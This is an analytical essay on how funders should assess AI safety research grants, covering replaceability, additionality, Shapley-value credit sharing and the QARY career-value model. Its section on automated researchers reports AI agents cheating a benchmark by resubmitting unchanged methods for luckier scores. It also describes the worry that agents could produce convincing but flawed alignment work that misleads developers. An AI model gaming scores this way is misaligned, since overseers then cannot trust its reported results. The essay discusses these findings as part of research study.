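Another argument in the discussion is that small speed-ups can be worth a lot. If important discoveries have to come in a fixed order, making this one a year early brings every later one forward by a year. This is right when all later work depends on getting the result, but most projects don't produce results like that. If the next step would have to wait for something else anyway, such as a more capable model to experiment on, getting this result early doesn't bring the later ones forward.

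These anecdotes come from people who chose their own examples, and one contributor took candidates from AI models he described as quite unreliable. The discussion is better evidence of how hard the judgement is. If well-informed people still disagree about Einstein after a century, an assessor with an hour for an application should give a range.

### What an assessor can check

The easiest check is whether anyone has already published or announced the work. An assessor can search recent papers, current grant lists and the projects that fellowship programmes advertise, then ask two researchers in the area who else is working on the problem. Announced dates tend to slip, so if a rival promises a result in month 12, the assessor might expect it in month 20. The assessor also has to judge whether the rival's version would serve the same purpose.

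AI companies have a commercial reason to do some safety work themselves. Customers complain when a model invents facts, and they won't trust an agent with their email if a stranger can hijack it with a hidden instruction. Companies will probably work on such problems whether or not a small grant funds the research. They have less reason to study a failure that would appear only in much more capable systems, or to publish a test that makes their product look bad. If a company does the work but keeps it private, a regulator who needs the result still has to wait for someone to publish it.

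If a project needs rare skills or access, other people may take longer to produce the result, so the late date should be later. Few people know both hardware security and arms control law, and few outsiders can study a model before its release. But the assessor should find out whether the applicant already has access or only hopes to get it, and whether the company would give it to somebody else.

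The researcher's version is much less likely to matter when more groups are working on the topic. If one other group has a 30% chance per year of delivering the test set, the researcher's version has a 33% chance of mattering. With three such groups working independently, the chance that at least one delivers in a given year rises to 66%, and the chance that the researcher's version matters falls to 8%. Crowding can also make the work worse. According to Kellogg Insight (2025), a business school magazine, Hill and Stein found that scientists in the most competitive protein races deposited their structures two months sooner than others did, and that their work was significantly lower in quality.

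A crowded topic may still need another careful study, because an independent replication can show that the original result was wrong. Assessors should judge such a project as a check on the earlier work and estimate how likely it is to change somebody's mind.

AI safety as a whole may be less crowded than its popular topics. Wen, Qiu and colleagues write in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that there are far more exciting directions than researchers to work on them. If so, there may be nobody else about to start on a typical idea. They give this shortage as a reason to have AI do the research, which would again change the odds that a result would have been produced anyway.

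### When AI agents can repeat the work

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to reduce ten known faults in language models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and made progress on all ten.

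For each fault, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five others then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each proposed a training method, wrote the code, trained a small model for about 30 minutes, checked its score on three to five public benchmarks and tried again. They could see one another's results but were not allowed to copy the behaviour of a stronger model. The researchers rejected any method that significantly reduced the small model's scores in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. For every fault, the leading method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

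To compare the agents with people, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety. Each researcher had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which the team then implemented. The ideas covered seven of the ten faults. On all seven, the agents' best method did better than the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score, while the human researchers closed 20%.

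The comparison favoured the agents. The people couldn't see a result and try again, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, which biases it upwards. Two of the three authors also work at the company that sells the model. But the difference in cost still matters. Five agents working for the full 48 hours cost $960 in model fees, at about $4 an hour each, plus computing time. One researcher's eight hours cost $1,200, at the study's rate of $150 an hour.

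The agents had clear targets throughout, and Chen and colleagues warn that their results may not extend to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. They did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. On Anthropic's blog, the same work has the broader title *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. This omits "well-characterized", which is an important restriction because the agents needed a benchmark to improve on.

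For projects that fit the restriction, an assessor can treat the agents as another team. If a person would deliver a training method against sycophancy in month 6, and somebody would otherwise use agents to produce an equally good method in month 8, the person's work matters with probability 2/60, or about 3%. The assessor still has to ask whether anybody would run the agents, since even an easy project can go undone if nobody thinks of it. In this case somebody probably would. Five months before Chen and colleagues published, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026) described an agent that reduces sycophancy, political bias and some jailbreaks. Both papers came out of Anthropic's fellowship programme, so they are not independent discoveries, but they do suggest that many people are working on the topic.

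Possible automation is also a reason to delay some research. Suppose agents that can do a project will exist at time a and need time d to finish it, and nobody will use the result before time u. If a + d ≤ u, the project can wait for the agents without loss. For example, if the agents are ready in month 18 and need two months, a result first needed in month 36 can wait, but one needed in month 12 can't. However, a and u are both guesses, and waiting is a mistake if the agents turn out to be late or unreliable.

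Cotton-Barratt gives a formula for how much a whole field should spend before waiting becomes better. Much as in the field-level formula for one more year of research, the chance that one more dollar solves the problem is k/z, where z is total spending so far and k is a constant. If a solution this year instead of next is worth B, a dollar of research now is worth kB/z. If keeping the dollar for later research gains i over the year, the field should keep spending until z = kB/i. With his illustrative values of k = 1/15 and i = 3%, total spending should reach about 2.2B.

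Now suppose AI progress will double the amount of research a dollar buys next year. Then i is 100%, and the best total falls to B/15, about a thirty-third of what it was. But the same progress may bring dangerous systems closer, which would make it much more valuable to have a solution this year instead of next. If B rose thirty-threefold, the field should spend as much as before. Rapid progress therefore strengthens the case for research that people need soon and weakens it for research that won't be used until much later.

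Work that directs the agents might also become more valuable, though the evidence differs by the kind of direction. Chen and colleagues started 30 runs from a human researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. The two groups did about equally well, so suggesting a method added little. In every run, however, people had already decided which faults mattered and which benchmarks measured them. The agents also relied on earlier human research. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods belonged to one family that built on a 2023 paper. A project that tunes a familiar method is thus competing with the agents, while one that introduces a new family of methods may give them something to build on.

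Somebody also has to check what the agents produce. An automated monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by agents that resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. The monitor may have missed other cases, and Chen and colleagues say that their agents were not trying hard to hide their cheating. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that automating alignment research is dangerous even if agents don't cheat. Much of this research consists of vague tasks with no reliable score, so honest agents could produce convincing work with systematic errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then be wrongly assured that their next system is safe. If they are right, research on finding such errors becomes more valuable as agents do more of the work.

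Agents may be able to do some of that checking too. *Can we safely automate alignment research* proposes that agents do much of the experimental work on methods of evaluating AI research, which could then help people trust agents with harder tasks. An assessor therefore can't assume that a project keeps its value because it has "evaluation" or "oversight" in the title. A more useful question is how quickly an agent could try an idea and find out whether it worked. An agent can test a training method against sycophancy in less than an hour. In a study of whether a model still behaves well after weeks of working alone, each attempt takes weeks, so five agents can't make 150 attempts in two days.

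## Would the project have gone ahead without this grant, and who gets the credit?

Even if nobody else would do the work, the applicant might do it without this grant. Another funder may pay for it, or the applicant may live on savings or work on it in the evenings and on weekends around a job. They may do a smaller version, for example by testing three models instead of ten. Or they may drop the project for other work, which could also be useful.

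Sometimes money isn't what holds a project back. *Long Term Future Fund April 2019 grant decisions* (2019) explains that the fund made only a small grant to Ought, a research organisation, because the fund managers understood that Ought had more trouble hiring people than raising money.

### What the grant changes

The grant's effect is an average over these outcomes:

$$E = p_{\text{other}}\,F + p_{\text{part}}(V - V_{\text{part}}) + p_{\text{small}}(V - V_{\text{small}}) + p_{\text{drop}}(V - A)$$

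The four probabilities are the chances of each outcome after a refusal, and they add up to 1. V is the value of the project as proposed, after allowing for other researchers who might produce the same result. V_part and V_small are the values of the part-time and reduced versions, including anything else useful the applicant does with the remaining time. A is the value of what the applicant does after dropping the project. F is the value of what the other funder does with its money if this grant saves it from paying.

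With invented numbers and V = 100:

| After a refusal | Chance | What the grant adds | Chance × addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another funder pays in full | 40% | 50 (that funder's next project) | 20 |
| The applicant works part-time | 20% | 100 − 60 = 40 | 8 |
| The project shrinks | 10% | 100 − 50 = 50 | 5 |
| The applicant does other work | 30% | 100 − 20 = 80 | 24 |
| Total | 100% | | 57 |

We would estimate the grant's effect at 100 if we assumed that a refusal ends the project and leaves the applicant idle, and at 37 if we forgot that the other funder can spend its money elsewhere.

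A is also easy to forget. Innovate UK, the British agency that funds business innovation, expects companies to add their own money to its grants. Its *Evaluation framework* (2021) counts this money as a cost, equal to the value of the company's next-best use of it. A researcher similarly gives up the next-best use of their time, which is often most valuable for the strongest applicants because they have the best alternatives.

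Academic science offers some evidence on what people do after a refusal. Williams reports in *Study: Winning an Early-Career Research Grant Begets More Funding* that researchers who scored just below the threshold for an important early-career award won half as much grant money over the next eight years as those just above it. This was partly because they were less likely to apply for other funding. According to Physics World, early-career applicants who were turned down by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) were 13% more likely to disappear from the agency's system over ten years, but other rejected applicants went on to do better. These studies follow people, not projects, so they can't show how often the refused project went ahead. They do suggest that an estimator shouldn't assume a good applicant will find the money elsewhere.

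### Measuring additionality

Economists who study innovation subsidies use "additionality" to mean the extent to which a grant causes work that would not otherwise have been done. If a company spends a subsidy on a project it would otherwise have funded with its own money, additionality is zero, however good the project is.

One way to measure a grant's effect is to compare the winners with similar applicants who lost. Ipsos' *Smart Grants Programme Evaluation* (2026) does this for an Innovate UK programme that awarded £531 million to 1,688 projects between 2019/20 and 2024/25. Unsuccessful applicants are a better comparison than companies in general, which would overstate the grants' effect because companies that apply are probably more innovative to begin with. But the unsuccessful applicants still differed from the winners in some ways, for example in size, as 73% were very small firms,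 compared with 65% of the winners. Ipsos therefore put most trust in a comparison with unsuccessful applicants who had scored above 70, which is usually a passing score in Innovate UK's other programmes. Of these, 67% were very small, and their research spending before the programme had followed a similar trend to the winners'.

The research spending data covered 597 winners and 1,340 of the high-scoring applicants that didn't win. Ipsos estimated that a grant raised a company's annual research spending by 5.4% and its research jobs by 7.1%, compared with what would have happened without it. It also estimated that the effect lasted at least four years.

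The 5.4% is a share of the company's research budget, so it doesn't show how much of the grant was additional. For a company that spends £1 million a year on research, 5.4% over four years comes to £216,000. That is less than the average award of about £315,000 per project, so some of the grant would have replaced the company's own money. For a company that spends £2 million a year, the same percentage comes to £432,000, so the grant would have led the company to spend more of its own money.

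In medical research, the effect of grants looks small. *The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) compared successful and unsuccessful applicants for standard NIH grants between 1980 and 2000. A grant worth about $1.7 million led to only one additional publication over five years, an increase of about 7%. An earlier version of the paper also covered postdoctoral fellowships, which are closer to the career grants that safety funders make. These also led to about one extra publication, but this was an increase of about 20% because the baseline was lower.

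Jacob and Lefgren suggest that the effect may be small because researchers who lose an NIH grant find other funding. If so, the figures understate what the grants achieve. When the NIH pays for a project, the other funder can support someone else, whose papers don't appear in the comparison. A study of winners and losers therefore captures what the losers did next but leaves out F in the formula.

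### How one funder's money moves another's

Sempere gives an example with made-up amounts. The Against Malaria Foundation spends $1 million on bed nets. Otherwise, the British aid department would have spent $500,000 on nets, but now it spends that money on something half as valuable. The foundation's counterfactual impact is therefore $1,000,000 − $500,000 + $250,000, or $750,000 worth of nets. If the foundation's spending instead persuades the Gates Foundation to add $400,000 that would otherwise have gone to something half as valuable, the impact is $1,000,000 + $400,000 − $200,000, or $1.2 million.

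Safety funders' budgets have been linked in the same way. The Long-Term Future Fund's *May 2021* (2021) report lists 27 grants worth about $1.65 million and two more, worth $120,000, that the fund referred to private funders. The fund had also applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund for $1 million to $1.5 million. An applicant rejected by one of these funders might therefore have received money from another, or from the same original donor by a different route.

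These links give funders a reason to hide their plans. GiveWell's *Donor coordination and the “giver's dilemma”* describes two donors who are each willing to fill the same gap in a charity's budget. Whoever learns of the other's plan can give nothing and spend the money elsewhere, so each does better by keeping quiet and waiting. *Philanthropic coordination* describes two donors who share a favourite charity but disagree about the next best. Each gives to their own second choice, expecting the other to fund the favourite, which then gets nothing.

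In 2014, a donor told GiveWell of a plan to give $1 million to SCI, one of the charities GiveWell recommended. GiveWell thought SCI should raise $6.3 million in total, and the donor wanted it to raise more. If GiveWell had accounted for the planned gift, it would have recommended that others give $1 million less, and the gift would have added nothing to the total. If the donor had stayed silent until the end of the giving season, SCI would have raised $7.3 million. GiveWell and the donor agreed on the midpoint, $6.8 million.

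The midpoint may not be fair. Sempere (2020), in *Shapley Values II*, argues that the parties should divide the gain from cooperating, which depends on what each would otherwise have done. Sempere considers an even split too harsh if the donor had a good alternative use for the money. Hoffman, in *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding*, objects that such bargaining treats other donors as opponents before they have done anything wrong. He also thinks the large difference in size between the donors should affect what counts as a fair share.

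### The applicant's incentive

The applicant usually knows the most about what would happen if the grant were refused, but also has the most to lose from an honest answer. Admitting that the work would happen anyway gives the funder a reason to spend the money elsewhere.

Suppose that 100 people apply and 50 of them would go ahead without the grant. The 50 who need it say so, and so do 40 of the others. Of the 90 who claim to need the money, 50, or 56%, are right. The funder would have guessed 50% before asking, so the claim is almost no evidence of need. The ten who admit that they would go ahead anyway are much easier to believe, because the admission may lose them the grant. If the funder refuses those ten and funds the rest, it pays for 40 projects that would have happened anyway and rejects only the applicants who admitted they didn't need the grant.

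In a discussion called *Could the Fund managers explain how they manage conflicts of interest*, one AI safety researcher says he told the Long-Term Future Fund on his application that he didn't really need the money, and the fund turned him down. He gives other possible reasons for the rejection, including that he had put little effort into the application and had no public posts until recently. We can't tell how much the admission mattered, but other applicants who read his story may conclude that being this candid would hurt their chances.

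Applicants can give a wrong answer honestly, because people are bad at predicting what they would do after a disappointment. Someone who has just written a proposal may find it hard to imagine either giving up or carrying on unpaid. Applicants can also make a project depend on the grant by waiting for the decision when they would otherwise have started work in the evenings. Funders have a similar bias, since they would like to believe that their grants made the difference.

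### Checks and what they cost

A funder can ask about other pending applications, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund did. Suppose an applicant has three, each with a 30% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 66% (1 − 0.7³) if the decisions are independent, but only 30% if all three funders would decide the same way. Safety funders often consult the same people, so the real figure is probably in between. Asking takes little time, but a funder who then waits for the other decisions may leave the applicant without an income for months, and if all four funders wait for each other, the project won't be funded at all.

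Past unpaid work is harder to fake. Somebody who has spent six months on a project without pay will probably continue in some form without the grant. But savings run out, and evening work may not be enough for the next stage. Unpaid work also shows commitment and skill, so a funder who counts it against applicants will lose some of the best ones and teach the rest not to start before they are paid.

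A funder can learn what the full grant would add by offering part of it. If an applicant asks for $60,000 and accepts $30,000 for the same plan, half of the request was unnecessary. But some projects don't work at half the size. A researcher who can afford only half of the necessary computing time may get no usable result. Applicants who expect cuts will also ask for more than they need.

A ten-minute conversation with another funder may settle whether that funder would pay for the project. But applicants may not want funders to share their details, and sharing opinions spreads mistakes. If one sceptical grantmaker persuades three others, the applicant loses four chances because of one person's judgement.

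Funders can also ask rejected applicants a year later what they did, which is a small version of the comparison in the Smart Grants evaluation. By then the applicants have less reason to mislead the funder, at least if they don't plan to apply again. But if 20 out of 50 say they went ahead, the true rate could plausibly be between 26% and 54%. Those who gave up may also be less likely to reply. Funders can use the results as a starting estimate of p_drop, but they can't tell from them what the next applicant will do.

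### When two parties both claim the whole result

Suppose a researcher and a fund produce a result worth 12 units, and neither could have done it without the other. The counterfactual impact of each is then 12. Both figures are correct, but a donor who adds them up will believe that the two achieved 24. If the project also needed a mentor and a company that lent its computers, the four parties could claim a total of 48.

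The Shapley value avoids this double counting. Imagine that the parties join one at a time, and give each the value that it adds when it joins. Then average over every possible order:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!}\sum_{\text{orders}}\left[v(S_i \cup \{i\}) - v(S_i)\right]$$

Here n is the number of parties, S_i is the group that joined before party i, and v is the value that a group can produce on its own. With only the researcher and Fund A, the parties can join in two orders. In each order, the first to join adds nothing and the second adds 12, so each has a Shapley value of 6.

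Now add Fund B, which would have paid if Fund A had not. To keep the example simple, assume that neither fund has any other use for its money. There are six orders:

| Order of joining | Researcher adds | Fund A adds | Fund B adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher, Fund A, Fund B | 0 | 12 | 0 |
| Researcher, Fund B, Fund A | 0 | 0 | 12 |
| Fund A, researcher, Fund B | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Fund A, Fund B, researcher | 12 | 0 | 0 |
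| Fund B, researcher, Fund A | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Fund B, Fund A, researcher | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 8 | 2 | 2 |

The researcher's counterfactual impact is 12, and each fund's is 0 because the other fund would have paid for the project. The Shapley values still add up to 12, but more of that goes to the researcher, who is now harder to replace than either fund. With seven willing funds, the researcher's share would rise to 10.5. Fund B gets 2 units although it spent nothing, because Shapley values depend on what each party could have contributed, not on who actually paid.

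### The case for Shapley values

Sempere argued in 2019 that people should use Shapley values to choose what to do as well as to share credit. In one of his examples, Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. Together they can fund a $2,000 project worth 15 units of value, or each can fund a separate $1,000 project worth 10. If each expects the other to join the shared project, each calculates a counterfactual impact of 15 for joining and 10 for funding a separate project. They both join, and the world gets 15 units instead of 20. The Shapley value of joining is 7.5 for each of them, so they would choose the separate projects if they maximised their Shapley values.

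Judging people by their counterfactual impact can also leave no one responsible for a harm they caused together. Sempere imagines that ten people each copy and release GPT-2, an early language model, and that only the first release does any damage, 10 million units in total. Each person's counterfactual damage is zero, because the other nine would have released the model anyway. The Shapley value assigns a million units of damage to each person.

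Manheim (2023), in *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, applies the argument to funders. He thinks large donors who maximise their own counterfactual impact try to get others to pay instead of working with them to do the most good. His example is three teams who each have an independent 50% chance of developing a vaccine. Each team has a 12.5% chance of being the only one to succeed. If a vaccine is worth three times what one team costs, each team appears to return only 0.375 times its cost. A funder who judges them one by one would therefore support none, even though a single team working alone would return 1.5 times its cost.

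Toby Crisford replied in the comments that 12.5% is correct only if the other two teams are certain to go ahead. The figure is higher if they might drop out, and it is 50% if both do. He also suggested that three teams with the same goal could agree how many of them should try. Suppose a vaccine is worth 8, and each attempt costs 2 and has a 50% chance of success. One team gives an expected net value of 0.5 × 8 − 2 = 2, two teams also give 2, and three give only 1. After a correction from another commenter, each of the three teams has a Shapley value of one third. If a positive value is enough to persuade all three to try, they end up with 1 instead of 2. A defender of Shapley values can answer that teams should compare that third with their other options, but a team with no better option would still join.

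### Choosing a grant and sharing the credit

The Shapley value is least reliable when someone else's decision is nearly certain. For example, a donor with $5,000 might have to choose between two projects. The first would save three lives, but another donor is 99.9% sure to fund it, and extra money wouldn't help it. The second would save one life and has no other funder. A naive Shapley calculation treats both donors as equally able to fund the first project and credits each with 1.5 lives, so the first project looks better than the second. But the donor's money would save only 0.1% × 3 = 0.003 expected lives through the first project, compared with one life through the second.

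The example of Alice and Bob changes in the same way if Bob has already paid his $1,000 into the shared project and can't get it back. Alice now adds 15 units by completing it and 10 by going elsewhere, so she should complete it. If she still counts only 7.5 units for the shared project, she will wrongly go elsewhere.

One way to repair the calculation is to treat decisions that are already fixed as part of the background. The philosopher Toby Ord suggested using Shapley values only while the other parties' decisions are still "live", and Manheim agrees. If only one party still has a choice, its Shapley value equals its counterfactual impact. Manheim adds that large funders can rarely treat others' decisions as fixed, because other funders will see what they do this year and adjust next year. This is a good reason to include other funders' reactions in the estimate, but doing so doesn't require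 Shapley values. Michael St Jules made this point in the comments, arguing that Shapley values are for assigning credit and that a decision-maker should model the counterfactual better. Manheim then accepted that they were "the wrong tool", but complained that advice to model better gives no guidance on how to cooperate.

Funders should therefore choose grants by expected counterfactual impact, taking into account how other funders are likely to react. When several funders are still undecided, they should compare whole plans and pick the one with the highest total impact. Alice and Bob need only a short conversation to find the 20 units. Shapley values are better suited to sharing credit afterwards, for example when several funders report on the same project and want their claims to add up to its total impact.

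Even for that purpose, the answer depends on who counts as a separate party. If the researcher in the first example is two people and the project needs both, each of the three parties gets 4, and Fund A's share falls from 6 to 4 although it did nothing differently. Sempere lists this among the method's faults. Another is that it ignores effort. He imagines someone who hears of a worthwhile project and makes one phone call to a friend, who then supplies all the money and labour. If the project needed both the call and the friend, the caller and the friend each get half the credit.

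People who divide rewards between others seem to favor a mixture of an equal split and the Shapley value. *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory* (de Clippel and Rozen, 2020) reports an experiment in which impartial observers shared out money among people who could earn different amounts in different groups, and such a mixture described their choices well. In our example, the Shapley value gives the researcher 8 and each of the two funds 2, while an equal split gives each of them 4, so a half-and-half mixture would give the researcher 6 and each fund 3.

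## How much is the researcher's career gain worth?

When a newcomer asks for six months of funding, most of the project's value may come from what the newcomer does afterwards. One example is the software engineer from earlier, who wants to build a test for models that behave differently under observation. By the end of the project, the engineer might know how to run experiments on large models, know a dozen people in the field, and have a paper and a mentor's recommendation to show employers. The engineer would also have found out whether they are good at research.

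Only some of these career benefits improve later research. Skills make the engineer more productive in any research job, as do contacts who offer ideas or early criticism. A recommendation or a published paper mainly affects who gets a job. If a reference gets the engineer a job that the runner-up would have done equally well, it helps the engineer's career without benefiting the field.

In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that the strongest evidence for employers is having worked with the candidate or hearing from a trusted colleague who has. A reference from such a colleague helps the field when it leads an employer to choose the better of two candidates, or to fill a post that would have stayed empty. But some employers told MATS that three-month fellowship projects are often too short to show who can work without close supervision.

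Evidence about fit is useful even when it shows that someone is a poor fit. Suppose an applicant has a 30% chance of being a strong researcher, worth 1.5 average researchers, and a 70% chance of being a weak one, worth 0.2. They would be worth 0.5 in another useful job. If they enter research without a trial, their expected value each year is 0.3 × 1.5 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.59. If a project first reveals whether they are strong or weak, and they take the other job if they are weak, it rises to 0.3 × 1.5 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.80. So a project that persuades someone to leave research can be a success, even though it would look like a failure if we only counted alumni in safety jobs.

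### A formula for the career

For somebody who may or may not enter the field, the value is a product of four terms:

$$\text{Career value} = \Delta P \times Y \times q \times s$$

ΔP is the change in the person's chance of entering the field, Y is the number of working years they have left, q is the quality of their work relative to a reference researcher's, and s is the share of their work that does not displace another candidate's. The result is in quality-adjusted research years (QARYs).

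People often leave out s, or guess it, as Hazem did when he kept 30% of his effect. It can be broken down. Let m be the chance that the employer would otherwise have hired the runner-up, q_r the quality of the runner-up's work in the post, and v the value of what the runner-up does instead. Then

$$s = 1 - \frac{m\,(q_r - v)}{q}$$

Suppose the engineer's quality would be 0.8 and the runner-up's 0.7. Without the engineer, the runner-up would have had a 90% chance of getting the post, and in another job they produce 0.2. Then s = 1 − 0.9 × (0.7 − 0.2) / 0.8 ≈ 44%. If the runner-up were as good as the engineer and would produce nothing useful elsewhere, s would be only 10%.

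The term v is hard to estimate because a runner-up who takes another safety job may displace a third person, who may displace a fourth. The chain ends when somebody leaves the field or takes a post that would have stayed empty, and v has to include everything that happens along the chain. In a field with many unfilled posts, chains are short and s is high. For a person who starts an organisation, s can exceed 1, since founders create posts for others.

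Suppose the grant raises the engineer's chance of a safety career from 20% to 35%, with 15 working years left. The career value is 0.15 × 15 × 0.8 × 0.44, or about 0.79 research years. Only the 15-point increase counts, because the engineer had a 20% chance without the grant. Using the full 35% would more than double the estimate.

### People who were coming anyway

Many applicants have already decided on safety research, and for them ΔP is close to zero. A project can still bring them into the field sooner or make their work better. With P₀ for the chance that they enter in any case, a for the years gained and Δq for the rise in quality, this second route is worth

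$$P_0 \times (a \times q \times s + Y \times \Delta q)$$

The gain in quality needs no discount for displacement, because the person improves in a post they would have held anyway. For example, suppose a PhD student is 80% likely to enter the field, and a fellowship brings them in six months earlier and raises their quality from 0.8 to 0.9. With 15 years left and the same s as before, the gain is 0.8 × (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.44 + 15 × 0.1), or about 1.3 research years, compared with 0.79 for the engineer. Nearly all of it comes from the higher quality, so the total depends on how long the improvement lasts. If the student would have learned the same things on the job within three years, the total falls to about 0.38.

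MATS aims mainly at this second route. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs it, argues that turning an outsider into a researcher takes a long time, has a high drop-out rate, and often requires an apprenticeship with one of the few available mentors. He describes many rejected applicants as very proficient, some with safety research experience. This supports his choice of people who are nearly ready, but it also lowers s for the fellowship place itself, because another proficient person would have taken the place if the chosen fellow had not.

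Funders have rarely put figures on a researcher's career gain. The Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019) report describes a $10,000 grant to Joar Skalse, an Oxford student who wanted to study machine learning so that he could do productive safety research "sooner than otherwise". The fund manager mostly cited Skalse's ability. Skalse had co-written a paper that the manager considered among the most important of the year, although the manager didn't know how much Skalse had contributed to it. The report doesn't estimate how much sooner the research would come.

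In the same round, the fund gave Stag Lynn $23,000 to spend a year improving skills such as programming and game theory. Here the manager did compare the grant with the alternatives, and expected Lynn to contribute more to reducing existential risk this way than by finishing his degree or taking a full-time job. He cited Lynn's intelligence, altruism and record of useful work, including strong results in mathematics olympiads. The report discloses that the manager was sharing a home with Lynn at the time, and a second manager also gave a favourable opinion. The comparison addresses the first question an estimator should ask, which is what the researcher would do without the grant. However, the manager gave no figure for the chance that Lynn would end up in safety research, and it was not yet clear what Lynn would work on.

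### The Center for AI Safety's research years

The fullest published attempt to estimate this is a 2023 model of training programmes run by the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, and other organisations. The Center commissioned the model. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* gives the definitions and the results for students, and a companion analysis covers events for professionals.

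In this model, one QARY is a year of 2,000 hours by a research scientist of average ability for the machine learning community. The scientist works today, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant as adversarial robustness, the study of how to stop deliberately misleading inputs from fooling an AI model. A professor counts as 10 such scientists, and an engineer or a PhD student as 0.1. Research on trojans, hidden faults that make an AI model misbehave when its input contains a trigger, counts as 10 times as relevant as adversarial robustness.

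Over a career of up to 60 years, each participant is worth

$$\text{QARYs} = e \times a \times \int_0^{60} h(t)\, r(t)\, p(t)\, d(t)\, k(t)\; dt$$

Here e is the weight for the type of researcher, including the chance of becoming one, and a is ability. Inside the integral, h is the share of a full year spent on research, r is the relevance of the topic, p is productivity relative to the person's peak, d is the discount for later research, and k is the chance of still being in AI.

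The modellers calculate this with and without the programme and take the difference. In their simplest example, ten undergraduates each have a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist two years from now, and none of the discounts apply. With the programme, they would work on robustness, which gives 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs each. Without it, they would have the same careers but work on topics irrelevant to safety, which gives zero. A $200,000 programme therefore produces 11.6 QARYs, or 58 per $1 million.

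The full model lets the programme change both the chance of a research career and the relevance of the topic, so it subtracts what participants would otherwise have done. It has no term for effects on other people, which is equivalent to always setting s to 1. A student who wins a place in a top PhD programme therefore counts in full, even if the student who lost that place would have worked on the same problems.

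These are some of the results, with the number of people and the two per-person columns worked out from the published totals:

| Programme | People | Cost per person | QARYs per person | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship (ten days for high-school students) | about 110 | $80,000 | 0.38 | 4.7 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | about 24 | $2,100 | 0.7 | 340 |
| Social event at NeurIPS, a machine learning conference | about 310 | $17 | 0.48 | 29,000 |

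The last column varies by a factor of about 6,000, but the benefit per person varies by a factor of less than two, so almost all the variation comes from cost. The social event cost $5,200 in total, and the modellers roughly defined an attendee as someone who stayed for more than five minutes.

Oddly, a conference party does more for a person's research than a ten-day fellowship, because of two assumptions. First, many of the people at the party were already professors, each of whom counts as 10 scientists, so a tiny shift in their interests is worth a lot. Second, the high-school students in the fellowship would do most of their research many years later, and research loses 20% of its value in the model for each year of delay. A research year that begins eight years from now, about when a third-year undergraduate might finish a PhD, is worth only 0.8⁸ = 17% of one today. Together with the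 allowances for productivity and for people leaving AI, this discount cuts the Atlas result by a factor of about 70 and the results for the conference events by a factor of 14.

One commenter found that, in the code, the party raised the average relevance of an attendee's research from about 0.21 to 0.26, a gain of 25%. The commenter was surprised that a social event could add half a research year per person. The code also seemed to assume 400 attendees in one place and about 312 in another.

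Other readers asked about the comparison cases. The model estimates that paying one research scientist to work on trojans for a year, at a cost of $500,000, produces 84 QARYs. A modeller explained that the scientist is 10 times as able as average and works on a topic 10 times as relevant, which multiply to 100 before discounts reduce the total to 84. The calculation also assumes that the scientist would otherwise do nothing relevant to safety. Another reader found that the ability variables in the published code were all set to 1 and asked where the tenfold ability came from, but nobody answered.

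The modellers acknowledged that most of their inputs were second-hand guesses, made after "a short moment of thought", which the team then adjusted for consistency. The organisers of the Atlas Fellowship were too busy to comment, so the team tried to err on the generous side. Relevance matters most, and reasonable people could disagree about it enough to change a result a thousandfold. The team estimated it by asking programme organisers what participants worked on before and after. It acknowledged that this method was not robust and recommended comparing participants' research records with those of a control group.

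The discount rate has much less effect on the ranking of the student programmes, because most of them produce researchers at about the same time. It matters more when a funder compares students with professionals. The team defended its 20% rate by arguing that new research topics grow quickly, so early researchers have more influence. Someone who thinks the best safety research will only be possible with more advanced models could reasonably use a negative rate.

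The QARY has had some later use, including in Hazem's calculator. Someone also used it to estimate the value of AI Safety Camp, a programme where newcomers do research in teams, assuming that $30,000 produces one new researcher who contributes 10 QARYs, or 333 QARYs per $1 million. A reader familiar with the model replied that at a 20% discount rate even an endless career is worth only 5 years of research done now. The author then reduced the 10 years to 4.5, assumed that only half the participants would become scientists, and arrived at about 75 QARYs per $1 million. A three-year delay before the research starts would roughly halve that again. A commenter asked whether the Center for AI Safety itself had changed its programmes because of the results or still used the approach, but that question also has no reply.

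The model is more useful for showing which inputs determine the answer than for ranking programmes. It can't justify moving $1 million from student stipends to conference parties, because nobody could spend $1 million on parties of this kind. In an example from the companion analysis, a conference workshop cost $110,000 and produced 360 QARYs, while a hypothetical version with smaller prizes costs $35,000 and produces 250. The extra $75,000 therefore buys 110 QARYs, or about 1,500 per $1 million, less than half the workshop's average of 3,300.

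### Are junior researchers the scarce input?

The missing term s depends on which people the field is short of. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Żurek (2026) reviewed about three years of posts and documents on hiring. She expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to graduate from research fellowships in 2026, although many of these programmes accept fewer than 3% of applicants.

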